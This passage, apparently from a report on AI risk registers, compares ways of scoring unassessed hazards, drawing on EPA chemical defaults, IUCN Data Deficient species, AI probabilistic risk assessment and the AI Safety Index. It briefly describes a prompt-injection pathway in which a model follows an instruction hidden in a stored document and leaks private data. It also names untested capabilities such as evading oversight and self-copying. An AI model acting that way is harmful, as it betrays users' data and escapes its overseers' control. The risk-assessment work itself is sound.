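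Under an IPCC rule, authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern. This keeps a scientific report readable, but it would do harm in a risk register, because a company that applied the rule would delete poorly understood hazards that nobody had yet recognised as major.

Most companies could record a status code and a score range on every row. Ratings for evidence and agreement are worth the extra time where severity is high. Distributions are worth including only where there are data or a proper expert survey to support them. The EU Code lets the provider express a risk estimate as a distribution, a matrix or a single word such as "moderate".

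### How flags get lost

The flag on an unassessed hazard can be lost when somebody condenses the register for senior managers. Suppose a category contains three hazards, with scores of 4, 6 and "5 to 25". Spreadsheets usually skip cells without a number when they calculate an average, so the category gets a 5. Using both ends of the range gives an average between 5 and about 11.7, so the spreadsheet has presented the best possible case as the result. The summary should show both the low and high averages, with "2 of 3 assessed" beside them. It should also show the highest possible score, 25, because an average can hide one very serious hazard among several minor ones.

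A typical heat map colours scores below some limit green, and software that treats a blank as zero will colour a missing assessment green too. The designer should make the software check for missing assessments before it applies any limit, and give those cells a colour from outside the scale, such as striped grey. On a grid of severity against likelihood, loss of control should appear as a bar across all five likelihood columns in the top severity row, because placing a single dot would mean guessing the likelihood.

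Summaries often leave out unassessed hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method that ends with a report card combining the estimates "from all assessed risks". The method also includes a systematic search for hazards and written records of evidence and assumptions, so the gaps may well be recorded elsewhere. But an executive who reads only the report card could mistake the total for the risk of the whole system. Any such summary should begin with how many hazards were listed and how many were assessed, then name the most severe unassessed ones.

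Published summaries also need to record missing assessments. Under the EU Code, providers publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A provider could name the hazards it has not assessed without revealing much about its technology, although it might have a good reason to withhold details of a specific weakness.

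The same document can also give reasons for leaving out a hazard. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, the company promises that its model cards, the documents that describe its models, will list the risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. The sample leaves nuclear weapons out of one of its risk tiers because nuclear materials are extremely hard to obtain. A nuclear expert could check that reason, but would have nothing to check if the hazard were left out without explanation.

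Finally, the flag for a missing assessment can be lost when someone copies a result from an older model. Copying is often reasonable, and the EU Code allows it when the earlier assessment is still appropriate. The Code also gives providers fewer duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must justify the comparison in its Model Report, but it doesn't, for example, have to publish a summary of that report.

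The reference model may itself not have been fully assessed. It must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. Other conditions also apply, including that the provider knows enough about the model's capabilities and safeguards. If a provider compares a new model with an older one that qualified without the full assessment, some tests may never have been run on either model.

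When the model version changes, the register software should automatically switch every "assessed" flag to "out of date" until the owner either repeats the test or writes down why the old result still applies. Keeping an old result needs some care, because Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can become anchored on earlier values more than the evidence justifies. Reviewers who write down their own range before they see the old score are less likely to copy it.

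## Choosing a value for an unassessed item

A register can list a hazard as "not assessed, 5 to 25", but ranking the hazards requires a single value or a rule that works without one. Chemical regulators and conservationists have argued since at least the 1990s over what value to enter for unassessed items, and conservationists have been able to check how some unassessed species turned out.

### Four choices

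Suppose a developer has scored ten comparable hazards on a scale of 1 to 25, and nobody has assessed an eleventh. The ten scores are 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 16. The table shows the score each default would give the eleventh, including two common versions of the precautionary default. The last row shows the range instead of a single value.

| Choice | Formula for the score s | Eleventh hazard |
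|---|---|---|
| Low default | s = lowest score on the scale | 1 |
| Average default | s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | 70 / 10 = 7 |
| Precautionary default, 90th percentile | s = the smallest assessed score that at least 90% of assessed scores do not exceed | 12 |
| Precautionary default, maximum | s = highest score on the scale | 25 |
| No single value | lowest possible score ≤ s ≤ highest possible score | 1 to 25 |

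The best single value depends on how serious it is to score the hazard too low or too high. In the next table, the eleventh hazard is assumed to be equally likely to have any of the ten known scores. The table shows the average penalty for error, first with a penalty of 1 for each point too low or too high, then with the penalty for each point too low raised to 9.

| Value entered | Both errors cost the same | Underestimates cost nine times as much |
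|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 54 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 17 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 9 |
| 25 | 18.0 | 18 |

When both errors are equally bad, the mean does best of the four, although the median, 6, would do slightly better at 3.2. When underestimates are nine times as bad, the best of the four is 12. In general, if a point too low is k times as bad as a point too high, the best value is the k/(k + 1) quantile of the possible scores, so k = 9 gives the 90th percentile. The maximum does badly in both columns. Even at nine to one, it does slightly worse than the mean because none of the ten hazards scores that high.

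These results hold only if the eleventh hazard resembles the other ten, and often it doesn't.

### Treating the unknown as harmless

The best argument for a low default is that acting without evidence leads to needless restrictions. For example, a regulator that restricted every untested chemical would restrict many harmless ones. Scientists may also have tested the most worrying chemicals first, in which case the rest should be safer on average.

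The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), which a committee wrote for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), criticises this practice in detail. Analysts cannot finish a risk assessment without filling every gap with some assumption, and the committee calls an unstated assumption a "missing default". For example, analysts who know nothing about how two quantities are related often treat them as independent, which amounts to assuming a correlation of zero.

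EPA had no explicit default for untested chemicals. When the agency had too little information to judge whether a chemical causes cancer, it assigned no cancer potency, so the chemical added nothing to the estimated cancer risk. For other illnesses, EPA normally calculated a reference dose, a daily amount that is probably safe over a lifetime. It took a dose from animal studies, such as one at which researchers saw no harm, and divided it by an uncertainty factor for each gap in the evidence.

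However, EPA set no reference dose if the product of these factors exceeded 3,000. Factors of 10, 10, 10 and 3 reach that limit, and another factor of 3 for one more gap would raise the product to 9,000. A chemical could therefore have no safe limit because scientists knew so little about it.

With few exceptions, EPA gave no weight to chemicals without these numbers in its decisions about air, drinking water and hazardous waste sites. In 2009 the vast majority of chemicals in production lacked at least one of them. The committee pointed out that this makes it impossible to compare chemicals meaningfully. If a factory replaces a moderately toxic solvent with an untested one, the factory's estimated risk falls even if the new solvent is more toxic. The estimate for a waste site is also hard to interpret if the site contains many untested chemicals.

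In *A risk‐neutral default for chemical risk management*, Hansson and Rudén (2008) describe the same practice in the classification and labelling of industrial chemicals, and argue that it is hard to defend in decision theory. In standard decision theory, the value of an uncertain outcome is the sum of the values of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one in ten of the tested chemicals in a group has a toxicity of 50 on some index, and the rest have a toxicity of 0. If an untested chemical is typical of the group, its expected toxicity is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Entering 0 would be right only if the chemical had no chance of being toxic.

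The regulator can record a 5 and still leave the chemical on sale, so although 5 may be too small to justify a restriction, that is no reason to record a lower value. A stronger argument for the low default is that scientists have already picked out the worst chemicals, since a quick check that finds nothing does lower the expected toxicity. But that check is an assessment, even if a weak one, and the register should cite it.

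### Using the average

Hansson and Rudén propose that regulators treat a chemical of unknown toxicity as if it had the average toxicity of the tested substances in its group. They define an index of acute toxicity (harm from a short exposure) and use it to calculate a default for industrial chemicals. They suggest the method could extend to other kinds of harm. The default is "risk-neutral" because it weighs each outcome only by its size and probability and gives bad outcomes no extra weight.

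The average is most useful for totals. If untested chemicals resemble tested ones, the overestimates and underestimates will roughly cancel out across a few hundred of them.

The average works less well for a decision about one item. Suppose the developer adds safeguards to any hazard that scores 10 or more. Every unassessed hazard gets a 7 and so no safeguards, although two of the ten assessed hazards score above 10. The developer can also record the 20% chance that an unassessed hazard scores above 10, then decide how large a chance it will accept.

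The developer can also understate the likelihood if it averages ratings to get a neutral default. If each step on a likelihood scale means "ten times as likely", the ratings 1 to 5 stand for relative likelihoods of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. An analyst who thinks all five are equally probable and averages the ratings will get 3, which stands for 100. The average of the likelihoods themselves is about 2,222, which is more than twenty times higher and corresponds to a rating of about 4.3.

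### Using a pessimistic value

Hansson and Rudén had earlier helped to develop a more cautious proposal. *Precautionary defaults* (Sandin, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2004) proposes such defaults as a tool for assessing chemical risks. The argument for them is that people need protection while the evidence is missing, and that overlooking a serious hazard usually does more harm than a false alarm.

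A precautionary default can draw on evidence that costs less than a full toxicity study. In *Precautionary defaults*, Sandin and colleagues conclude that precaution requires more science, and they suggest research on indicators such as how long a chemical persists and whether it turns up in polar regions or breast milk. A chemical found in the Arctic may have lasted long enough to travel there from a distant factory, which is a reason for caution before anybody measures its toxicity.

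Critics of precautionary defaults worry that the pessimistic assumption will become permanent. US pesticide law offers some evidence against this. A 1996 act requires EPA to apply a tenfold safety factor for infants and children unless it has enough evidence to choose a different one. The National Research Council reports that EPA found the tenfold factor unnecessary in 48 of 59 cases. The default did give way to evidence, but if EPA judged correctly, the default was also stricter than necessary in about four-fifths of these cases.

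The evidence needed to replace a default can be controversial. For boron, EPA lowered the total uncertainty factor from 100 to 66, using data on how quickly pregnant rats and pregnant women clear it from their bodies. All three external reviewers supported using the new data, but a scientist at an environmental group worried that EPA was moving away from defaults. The National Research Council committee recommended that EPA depart from a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", and that it publish specific criteria for deciding this.

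Publishing default values also makes them easier to correct. According to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025), EPA announced in November 2025 that it had put online the values it uses to estimate releases and workplace exposure when it lacks specific information about a new chemical, such as how much of it stays behind in factory equipment. EPA invites industry to send better data.

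The most serious objection to precautionary defaults is that pessimism about one option can push people towards a worse one. Suppose a developer's current monitoring system has a well-supported risk score of 16. A new system would probably score 7, but nobody has assessed it, so the developer gives it a 25 and keeps the current one. The National Research Council gives the example of fish, whose nutritional benefit has to be weighed against the risks from mercury and other pollutants. An overly cautious estimate of the pollution could lead people to give up a food that was good for them overall.

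The committee recommends applying defaults consistently when comparing chemicals. It also recommends stating how much uncertainty the defaults add when comparing a chemical with something they don't affect. The developer could do something similar by comparing the two monitoring systems at 7 as well as at 25. It would then see that its choice depends entirely on the default, which is a good reason to assess the new system before deciding.

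Experts also disagree about whether caution belongs in the score. The National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* recounts how an earlier committee debated whether to use the estimate most likely to be true or to follow "plausible conservatism", which favors scientifically respectable models that are unlikely to underestimate a risk by much. The committee reached no consensus and concluded that the choice ultimately depends on policy. It did recommend that inexpensive screening methods err on the side of caution, which makes sense because a chemical that passes the screening may not get a closer look.

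MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment against the argument that scientists must consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence is enough. The 2009 committee, by contrast, said that any set of defaults involves a value judgement about how to balance overestimates against underestimates, even if it weights them equally. The table above supports this, because 7 is better than 12 only for someone who has decided that both errors matter about equally. A register can accommodate much of both views if it records the range of possible scores without adjustment and the people who set the limits state separately how much worse they consider an underestimate.

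### Keeping the range

Keeping the range avoids inventing a value. But the National Research Council committee warned that replacing defaults with ranges of plausible assumptions could produce results too broad to help anyone choose between options. For example, a range of 1 to 25 on a 25-point scale includes every possible score, so it can't help a manager decide what to do.

A broad range can still be enough if both ends lead to the same decision. *A global assessment of the drivers of threatened terrestrial species richness* examines why some regions have more threatened species than others, but many species had too little data to show whether they were threatened. The study therefore repeated its analysis with 0%, 50% and 100% of those species counted as threatened. The results were similar each time, so it didn't need to choose a value.

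If different values in the range would lead to different decisions, the developer has to choose a default or gather evidence. As a compromise, the committee suggested that EPA keep the estimate based on the default as the main one and present a few plausible alternatives beside it.

The committee also described how EPA could narrow a range in stages:

1. Start with the full spread of potencies among tested chemicals, including the chance that the potency is zero.
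2. Narrow the spread by using data from chemicals with similar structures.
3. Narrow it again with short-term toxicity tests and other experimental results.
4. Where the chemical closely resembles well-studied ones, use their results to estimate its potency.

This approach gives an untested chemical a usable estimate long before anyone completes a full study. But the committee thought the approach would take 10 to 20 years to develop fully, and there was too little data on effects such as harm to the developing brain. The committee also warned that the first step could go wrong if scientists had chosen which chemicals to test because they already suspected they were harmful.

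### When tested items are a poor sample

Giving an unassessed item the average value of the assessed items assumes that the two groups are alike on average. That would be safe if people chose what to test at random, but they usually test what worries them or what is easy to test.

Suppose 50 of 200 chemicals are toxic, and scientists test 100 of the 200. The table shows how the result depends on which 100 they test.

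| How scientists choose | Toxic among the 100 tested | Toxic among the 100 untested |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 25% |
| By suspicion | 45% | 5% |
| By ease of testing | 10% | 40% |

The percentages in the first row are what the scientists would get on average. In the second row, their suspicions are usually right, so an average default of 45% greatly overstates the danger of the rest. In the third row, toxic chemicals are harder to test, perhaps because they break down in the laboratory, so an average default of 10% understates the danger. If toxic chemicals were easier to test, the average default would overstate it.

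A random sample can correct the error. Let p be the share of items that people have assessed, A the average among those items, and T the average for the whole group as estimated from a random sample. The average for the unassessed items is then:

U = (T − p × A) / (1 − p)

For the second row, this gives (25% − 0.5 × 45%) / 0.5 = 5%, as it should.

A real example comes from the Red List, in which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classifies species by their risk of extinction. *The use and misuse of herbarium specimens in evaluating plant extinction risks* reports that the list covered about 6% of known vascular plants (those with internal channels for water, including trees and flowers), and that 55% of the plants on it were threatened. In random samples, about 21% were likely to be threatened. The formula then gives (21% − 0.06 × 55%) / 0.94, or about 19%, for the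 plants not on the list. An average default of 55% would have been almost three times this estimate.

Sampling is also practical when nobody can assess everything. *Green Plants in the Red* notes that botanists were naming more than 2,000 new plant species a year, while IUCN's assessors were adding only about 1,500 plants a year to the Red List.

But even a random sample can have missing results, and the missing items may not be a random subset. *Implications for conservation assessment from flux in the botanical record* reports that assessors could not evaluate as many as 39% of the plants chosen at random for one Red List project, and that these were probably the rarest. If 21% of the other 61% are threatened, the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 13% (if none of the missing plants are threatened) to 52% (if all of them are).

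### How unassessed species turned out

The IUCN Red List has two categories for species whose extinction risk is unknown. A species is Not Evaluated if nobody has assessed it against the Red List criteria, and Data Deficient if assessors found too little information to judge its risk. IUCN (2012) tells users not to treat species in either category as safe, and says it may be appropriate to give them, especially Data Deficient ones, as much attention as threatened species until their risk can be assessed.

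The IUCN Red List guidelines discourage assessors from using Data Deficient too freely, because they can often infer a threat to a species from other evidence, such as habitat destruction. If the data fit everything from Least Concern, the safest category, to Critically Endangered, the assessor should choose Data Deficient. An assessor who can rule out Least Concern has to choose a threat level, even if the exact one is unclear. A risk register could use the same rule and reserve "not assessed" for hazards that could fall anywhere on the scale.

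Conservationists report three estimates of the share of species that are threatened. Suppose they have examined 1,000 species and found that 200 are threatened, 650 are not, and 150 are Data Deficient:

- The lower estimate counts all 150 as not threatened: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
- The best estimate assumes that they are threatened as often as the other species: 200 / (1,000 − 150) = 23.5%.
- The upper estimate counts all 150 as threatened: (200 + 150) / 1,000 = 35%.

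These estimates correspond to the low default, the average default and the maximum. The best estimate leaves out the 150 species, which has the same effect as assuming that 23.5% of them, about 35 species, are threatened. IUCN (2024) uses this estimate to rank groups of species by extinction risk. So IUCN uses an average default for statistics about whole groups but recommends more caution about individual species.

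The table shows the three estimates for some real groups. The palm figures come from *Comprehensive Red List Assessment Reveals Exceptionally High Extinction Risk to Madagascar Palms*, and the rest come from *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* (Sayer, Fernando and colleagues, 2025).

| Group | Data Deficient | Lower | Best | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar palms | 7% | 78% | 83% | 84% |
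| Amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles | 10% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Freshwater fish, dragonflies, damselflies, crabs, crayfish and shrimps | 23% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| Freshwater crabs, crayfish and shrimps only | 39% | 18% | 30% | 58% |

Apart from small differences such as rounding, the gap between the lower and upper estimates equals the share of species that are Data Deficient. It does not show whether those species are threatened.

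All three estimates leave out species that are Not Evaluated. *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* reports that only 8% of described species have been assessed. Anyone who counts only the threatened species on the Red List is using a low default for the other 92%. Our World in Data (2025) warns that such counts are probably far too low, particularly for insects, plants and fungi.

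In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) used a computer model to predict which Data Deficient species are threatened. They trained and tested it on 28,363 species of known status, using information such as the size of each species' range and the human pressures within it. The model classified 56% of 7,699 Data Deficient species as threatened, compared with 28% of the species with enough data. The figure ranged from 85% for amphibians to 26% for sharks and their relatives.

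When Borgelt and colleagues tested the model on species whose status they knew, at least a third of those it labelled threatened were not. A later Red List update allowed a better check, because IUCN had by then assessed 123 of the species that used to be Data Deficient. The model had labelled 94 of them (76%) correctly. It had classified 63 of the 123 as threatened, and the results imply that the true total was 62, because it had wrongly labelled species as threatened about as often as it had missed threatened ones.

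About half of these species were therefore threatened. A low default would have counted none of them as threatened, an average default of 28% about 34, and the maximum all 123. The average default came closest but was still 28 species too low. If half of the 150 Data Deficient species in the earlier example were threatened, the total would be 275 out of 1,000, or 27.5%, above the best estimate of 23.5% but well below the upper estimate. This evidence is limited because the 123 species are fewer than 2% of those in the study, and the species that gain data first may not be typical.

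Other studies suggest that the average default is often too low for species. *Harnessing the potential of integrated systematics for conservation* compares preliminary assessments of *Myrcia*, a group of plants, from 2007 and 2017 records. Most species that were Data Deficient in 2007 but had enough data by 2017 turned out to be threatened or close to it.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that a small range makes an animal both harder to find and easier to wipe out, so the species that are easiest to assess tend to be the safer ones. *Global priorities for conservation of reptilian phylogenetic diversity* finds that Data Deficient amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles have ranges about as small as those of threatened species, and are under similar pressure from people.

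The size of the difference is much less certain, and some evidence points the other way. *Applying habitat and population‐density models to land‐cover time series* predicts that only 22.3% of Data Deficient mammals and 18.9% of Data Deficient birds are threatened, while Borgelt and colleagues' model gave 61% for the mammals. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* predicts 29% for Data Deficient reptiles and 26% for those Not Evaluated, against 21% for assessed ones. Borgelt and colleagues' figure for Data Deficient reptiles was 59%, and they cite an earlier study that found 19%. The studies covered different sets of species, which explains some of the disagreement, but anyone who replaced the average default with a single model's prediction could still be badly wrong.

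### What carries over to AI capabilities

The formulas and the practice of calculating a result with low, average and high values work for AI, but the evidence about which value is closest to the truth doesn't apply. A small range makes a species both rare and vulnerable, but nobody has shown a similar link between how hard an AI capability is to test and how dangerous it is.

People choose AI tests partly by suspicion and partly by ease, so it is hard to guess whether the tested hazards are worse or milder than the untested ones. NIST's advice to measure the most significant risks first should make the tested hazards worse. But multiple-choice questions are easy to run and cannot show whether a model would evade oversight or copy itself, so some of the most severe hazards may be untested. A developer with twelve untested rows could choose three at random and assess them thoroughly. Three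 results would correct only roughly for the way tests are chosen, and some of the three may have no available test, but the sample would give the developer evidence about the untested rows that it cannot get from the rows people chose to test.

Developers also have few comparable items. IUCN can average over thousands of species, whereas a developer might have three assessed hazards, with scores of 4, 6 and 20. Their average is 10, but it falls to 5 if somebody decides that the third isn't comparable. The developer can test this method by hiding each known score and predicting it from the average of the other two. The predictions are 13, 12 and 5, which are wrong by 9, 6 and 15 points. The average error is 10 points, as large as the default, so the developer would do better to keep the range.

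A comparison that seems obviously relevant can also fail. Sayer and colleagues tested whether other data could show which places matter most for threatened freshwater species. The locations of threatened amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles were a good guide in one of their two tests, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and values near 1 are strong. Measures of water shortage and nitrogen pollution did worse than chance, although they sound more relevant to animals that live in water. A developer shouldn't assume, for example, that hacking scores will predict self-copying just because both involve computers.

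AI also changes much faster than the extinction risk of most species. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* reports that only about 1% of assessed species changed category each year between 2007 and 2024, and most of those changes came from new information or revised classification. So a five-year-old average can still be useful for species. New AI models can appear within months of each other and are usually more capable, so an average from older models will probably be too low. The developer should recalculate the average for each model and record which models were included.

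Another difference is that AI abilities tend to rise together. A model's general ability therefore gives some information about its untested skills, much as a chemical's structure does about its toxicity, and this helps to narrow a range in stages. But this correlation also means that several defaults can be wrong in the same direction at once.

Suppose a model has five unassessed capabilities, each with a 20% chance of being dangerous. On average one of the five will be dangerous, however they are related. If they are independent, the chance that all five are dangerous is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five depend on the same underlying skill, it is 1 in 5. A default set at the average gives the same total in both cases, so a developer that uses this default should also work out what would happen if every unassessed capability turned out to be dangerous.

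## How existing rankings and scoring systems treat missing ratings

Rankings already in use also have missing ratings. Of the four systems below, only an alert-ranking method for computer security has a published list of values to fill in for them. In the other three, what happens to a blank depends on how people collect and combine the ratings they do have.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment traces the chains of events that could lead to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Nuclear engineers use it to study how a reactor's core could be damaged. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method for AI and put it into a spreadsheet workbook.

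Assessors begin by breaking the AI system into "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act, such as an internet connection;
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer the harm.

They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, and hold everything else fixed. They then write out pathways from that aspect to a harm. For example, a model that stores outside documents might take in a malicious one, later follow an instruction hidden in it, and send somebody's private data to a stranger.

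Each pathway gets a severity level from 1 (at least one death or $10 million in damage) to 6 (at least 500 million deaths). It also gets a likelihood level from 0 (one in a trillion or less) to 8 (at least 1 in 10). A lookup table combines the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest in the whole assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because averaging would let mild scenarios dilute a severe one.

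When an overall score is the maximum of the individual ratings, leaving a rating blank has the same effect as setting it to 0. Suppose a team finishes three groups of aspects, with risk levels of 4, 5 and 6, and runs out of time for the fourth. The report card's overall figure is 6. If the fourth group contains a pathway of severity 6, its risk level would be between 6 and 9 unless the harm were practically impossible, so the correct overall figure could be as high as 9. Assessing more scenarios can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a hasty team will tend to report less risk than a thorough team examining the same system.

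The workbook records a code for the depth of each assessment, so readers can avoid comparing a quick scan with a detailed study. Wisakanto and colleagues also tell readers to consult the full log and a matrix that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. But an empty cell in that matrix could mean either that the system poses no such risk or that nobody wrote the scenario. The workbook assigns risk levels only to "completely assessed" scenarios, and the description of the report card sets no level for an aspect the team skipped.

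A gap inside a pathway does much less damage than a missing pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest splitting a likelihood into steps, for instance:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose nobody has tested whether the model has the ability, but the team estimates a 20% chance of misuse if it does and a 2% chance that misuse leads to a harm of severity 6. The table shows how the risk level depends on the probability that the model has the ability.

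| Chance that the ability exists | Chance of the harm | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 250 | 6 | 8 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,500 | 5 | 8 |
| 1% | 1 in 25,000 | 4 | 7 |
| 0% | None | 0 | 0 |

The levels are so broad that any guess from 1% to 100% gives a 7 or an 8. The harm drops out of the ranking only if the team treats the absence of a test as proof that the model lacks the ability. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors lower a likelihood by arguing that the model can't do something, but only with evidence.

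When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and then use the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. However, a harm that nobody has examined has no effect on the report card. To correct this, a team could write one rough scenario with a pessimistic likelihood for each skipped aspect before producing the report card.

### An expert survey of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from earlier classifications. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

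For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers. These were the five most severe risks if nobody adds further protections:

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
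|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. As with the Data Deficient species in the previous section, leaving out the missing ratings has the same effect as replacing them with the average of the rest. For environmental harm, this is equivalent to replacing 238 missing ratings with the mean of the other 34.

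This is a sensible way to treat people who know little about a subject, but specialists may worry more than other experts about their own field, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. If every group of specialists exaggerated equally, the order of the risks wouldn't change, but the top means are so close that even a small difference between groups could change it. If the 192 experts who didn't rate power centralisation had given it an average of 3.52, its mean would be about 3.51. With the other means unchanged, it would move from fourth place to first.

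Saeri and colleagues also asked experts which three risks worried them most, and every expert could choose from all the risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th on this question but 20th for severity. They suggest that experts may find some risks outside their field especially striking, or that the severity scale misses some of what concerns them. However, an expert who has never studied a risk will probably not choose it, and the count then treats it the same as a risk that the expert considered and thought minor. Unfamiliarity therefore tends to lower a risk's position in this ranking, but it has no direct effect on the severity averages.

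Experts could answer "Don't know" when they rated how vulnerable different groups and industries are to each risk, and how responsible different groups are for dealing with it. The methods section doesn't explain how the researchers counted these answers. This could matter because they reported a consensus only if, among other conditions, at least 90% of responses were within one point of the median. For example, if 74 of 100 experts gave a rating within one point of the median, 6 gave one further away and 20 answered "Don't know", the share within one point would be 92.5% if the "Don't know" answers were excluded and 74% if they were included.

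The methods section lists no "Don't know" option for severity. An expert who agreed to rate a risk but had no idea how bad it would be might put 20 points on each of the five levels. That answer has a mean severity of 3 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. For false information, it would lower the mean severity from 3.44 and raise the chance of catastrophe from 12.8%. MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the study, publishes a heatmap of the average points at each level, but readers can't tell from an average whether an expert who spread the points evenly didn't know the severity or had concluded that every outcome was equally likely.

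Saeri and colleagues left one risk, AI welfare, out of their main figures and published its ratings in the supplementary materials. Forty-eight experts rated this risk, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer harm, but the severity scale covered harms such as deaths, financial losses and violations of human rights. The instructions told experts to adapt the human rights column, and many found this difficult. The researchers warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

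Leaving AI welfare out of the ranking was better than ranking it on numbers that didn't measure it. But anyone who copies the main severity figure into a risk register will get 23 risks and may never see the warning. If the figure had included a row for AI welfare marked "not comparable", they would see that it had been left unranked.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than hazards. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine AI companies for 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it lets outsiders test a model before release. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0),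 and a company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

Most of the evidence is public, so a company that does good work without publishing it can look the same as one that does nothing. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Its methodology chapter gives no fixed value for missing evidence, and reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator.

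Missing evidence usually lowers a grade. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F for safety frameworks. The institute reports that DeepSeek has not published a framework and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also lack a published framework but received a D-, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. For these two companies, the reviewers therefore had some other evidence to use in place of the missing document.

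The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and all five scored higher overall than the four companies that didn't. This doesn't show that answering raised their scores, since companies that do more safety work have more to report, and Z.ai scored only 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. But not answering can lower a company's score, because answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing and because reviewers lose evidence that might have helped the company in other areas.

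A missing test can count against a company in the Index but make its models look safer on a hazard list. The Index criticises xAI, which received a D- for risk assessment, because its published evaluations contain no data on whether its models can do AI research. On a hazard list that raises a score only when somebody finds evidence of danger, the same gap would leave xAI's models with a low score for automated AI research.

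Giving the lowest mark for missing information has different effects in the two systems, because the lowest grade in the Index is the worst and the lowest score on a hazard list is the safest. Stelling and colleagues' study of developers' frameworks also penalized companies for omissions, but by a fixed rule that gave 0% for any practice a framework didn't mention. A company can improve its Index grade by running a test and publishing it, whereas a team that wants a low hazard score has a reason not to run one.

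Marking a company down for undisclosed information can penalize it for keeping some safety measures confidential, even when it has good reasons to do so. It can also reward a company for filling a gap with a false statement, because the institute can't check each company's claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

A company's grade can suffer if it doesn't disclose information that others publish, but if no company publishes it, the institute leaves the subject out of the grades. This is because the institute chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. For example, it doesn't assess how much they spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The grades therefore give companies no reason to be the first to disclose such information. An ungraded list of these subjects beside the results would at least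 show readers what the grades leave out.

### Filling in the midpoint

Software that watches a computer network for attacks can produce thousands of alerts a day, many of them false alarms, so analysts need to know which to investigate first. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, proposes a way to rank them. The method starts with a 0-to-10 severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for software weaknesses, and multiplies it by a number for the importance of the computer under attack: 1.0 for critical infrastructure, 0.8 for an important business system, 0.5 for a non-critical system and 0.2 for an isolated test system.

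Moran suggests entering 5.0, or medium severity, when the CVSS score is missing, and 0.5 when the importance is missing. The table shows how these defaults affect some alerts.

| Alert | Severity | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw, critical system | 9.8 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Medium flaw, critical system | 5.4 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Unscored flaw, critical system | 5.0 (filled in) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
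| Minor flaw, critical system | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Unscored flaw, system of unknown importance | 5.0 (filled in) | 0.5 (filled in) | 2.5 |

With one value missing, the alert stays in the middle of the scale. With both missing, it falls to 2.5, because multiplying two middle values gives a result below the middle. That places it below a minor flaw on a critical system, even if it is the severe flaw in the top row. The 0.5 is also not neutral, because Moran gives the same value to a system known to be non-critical. A risk register that multiplies severity by likelihood would have a similar problem, since two ratings of 3 out of 5 give 9 out of 25, well below the middle of the scale.

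The method then lowers the product for alerts that analysts know less about. The final score is:

R = c + κ × σ × log₁₀(h)

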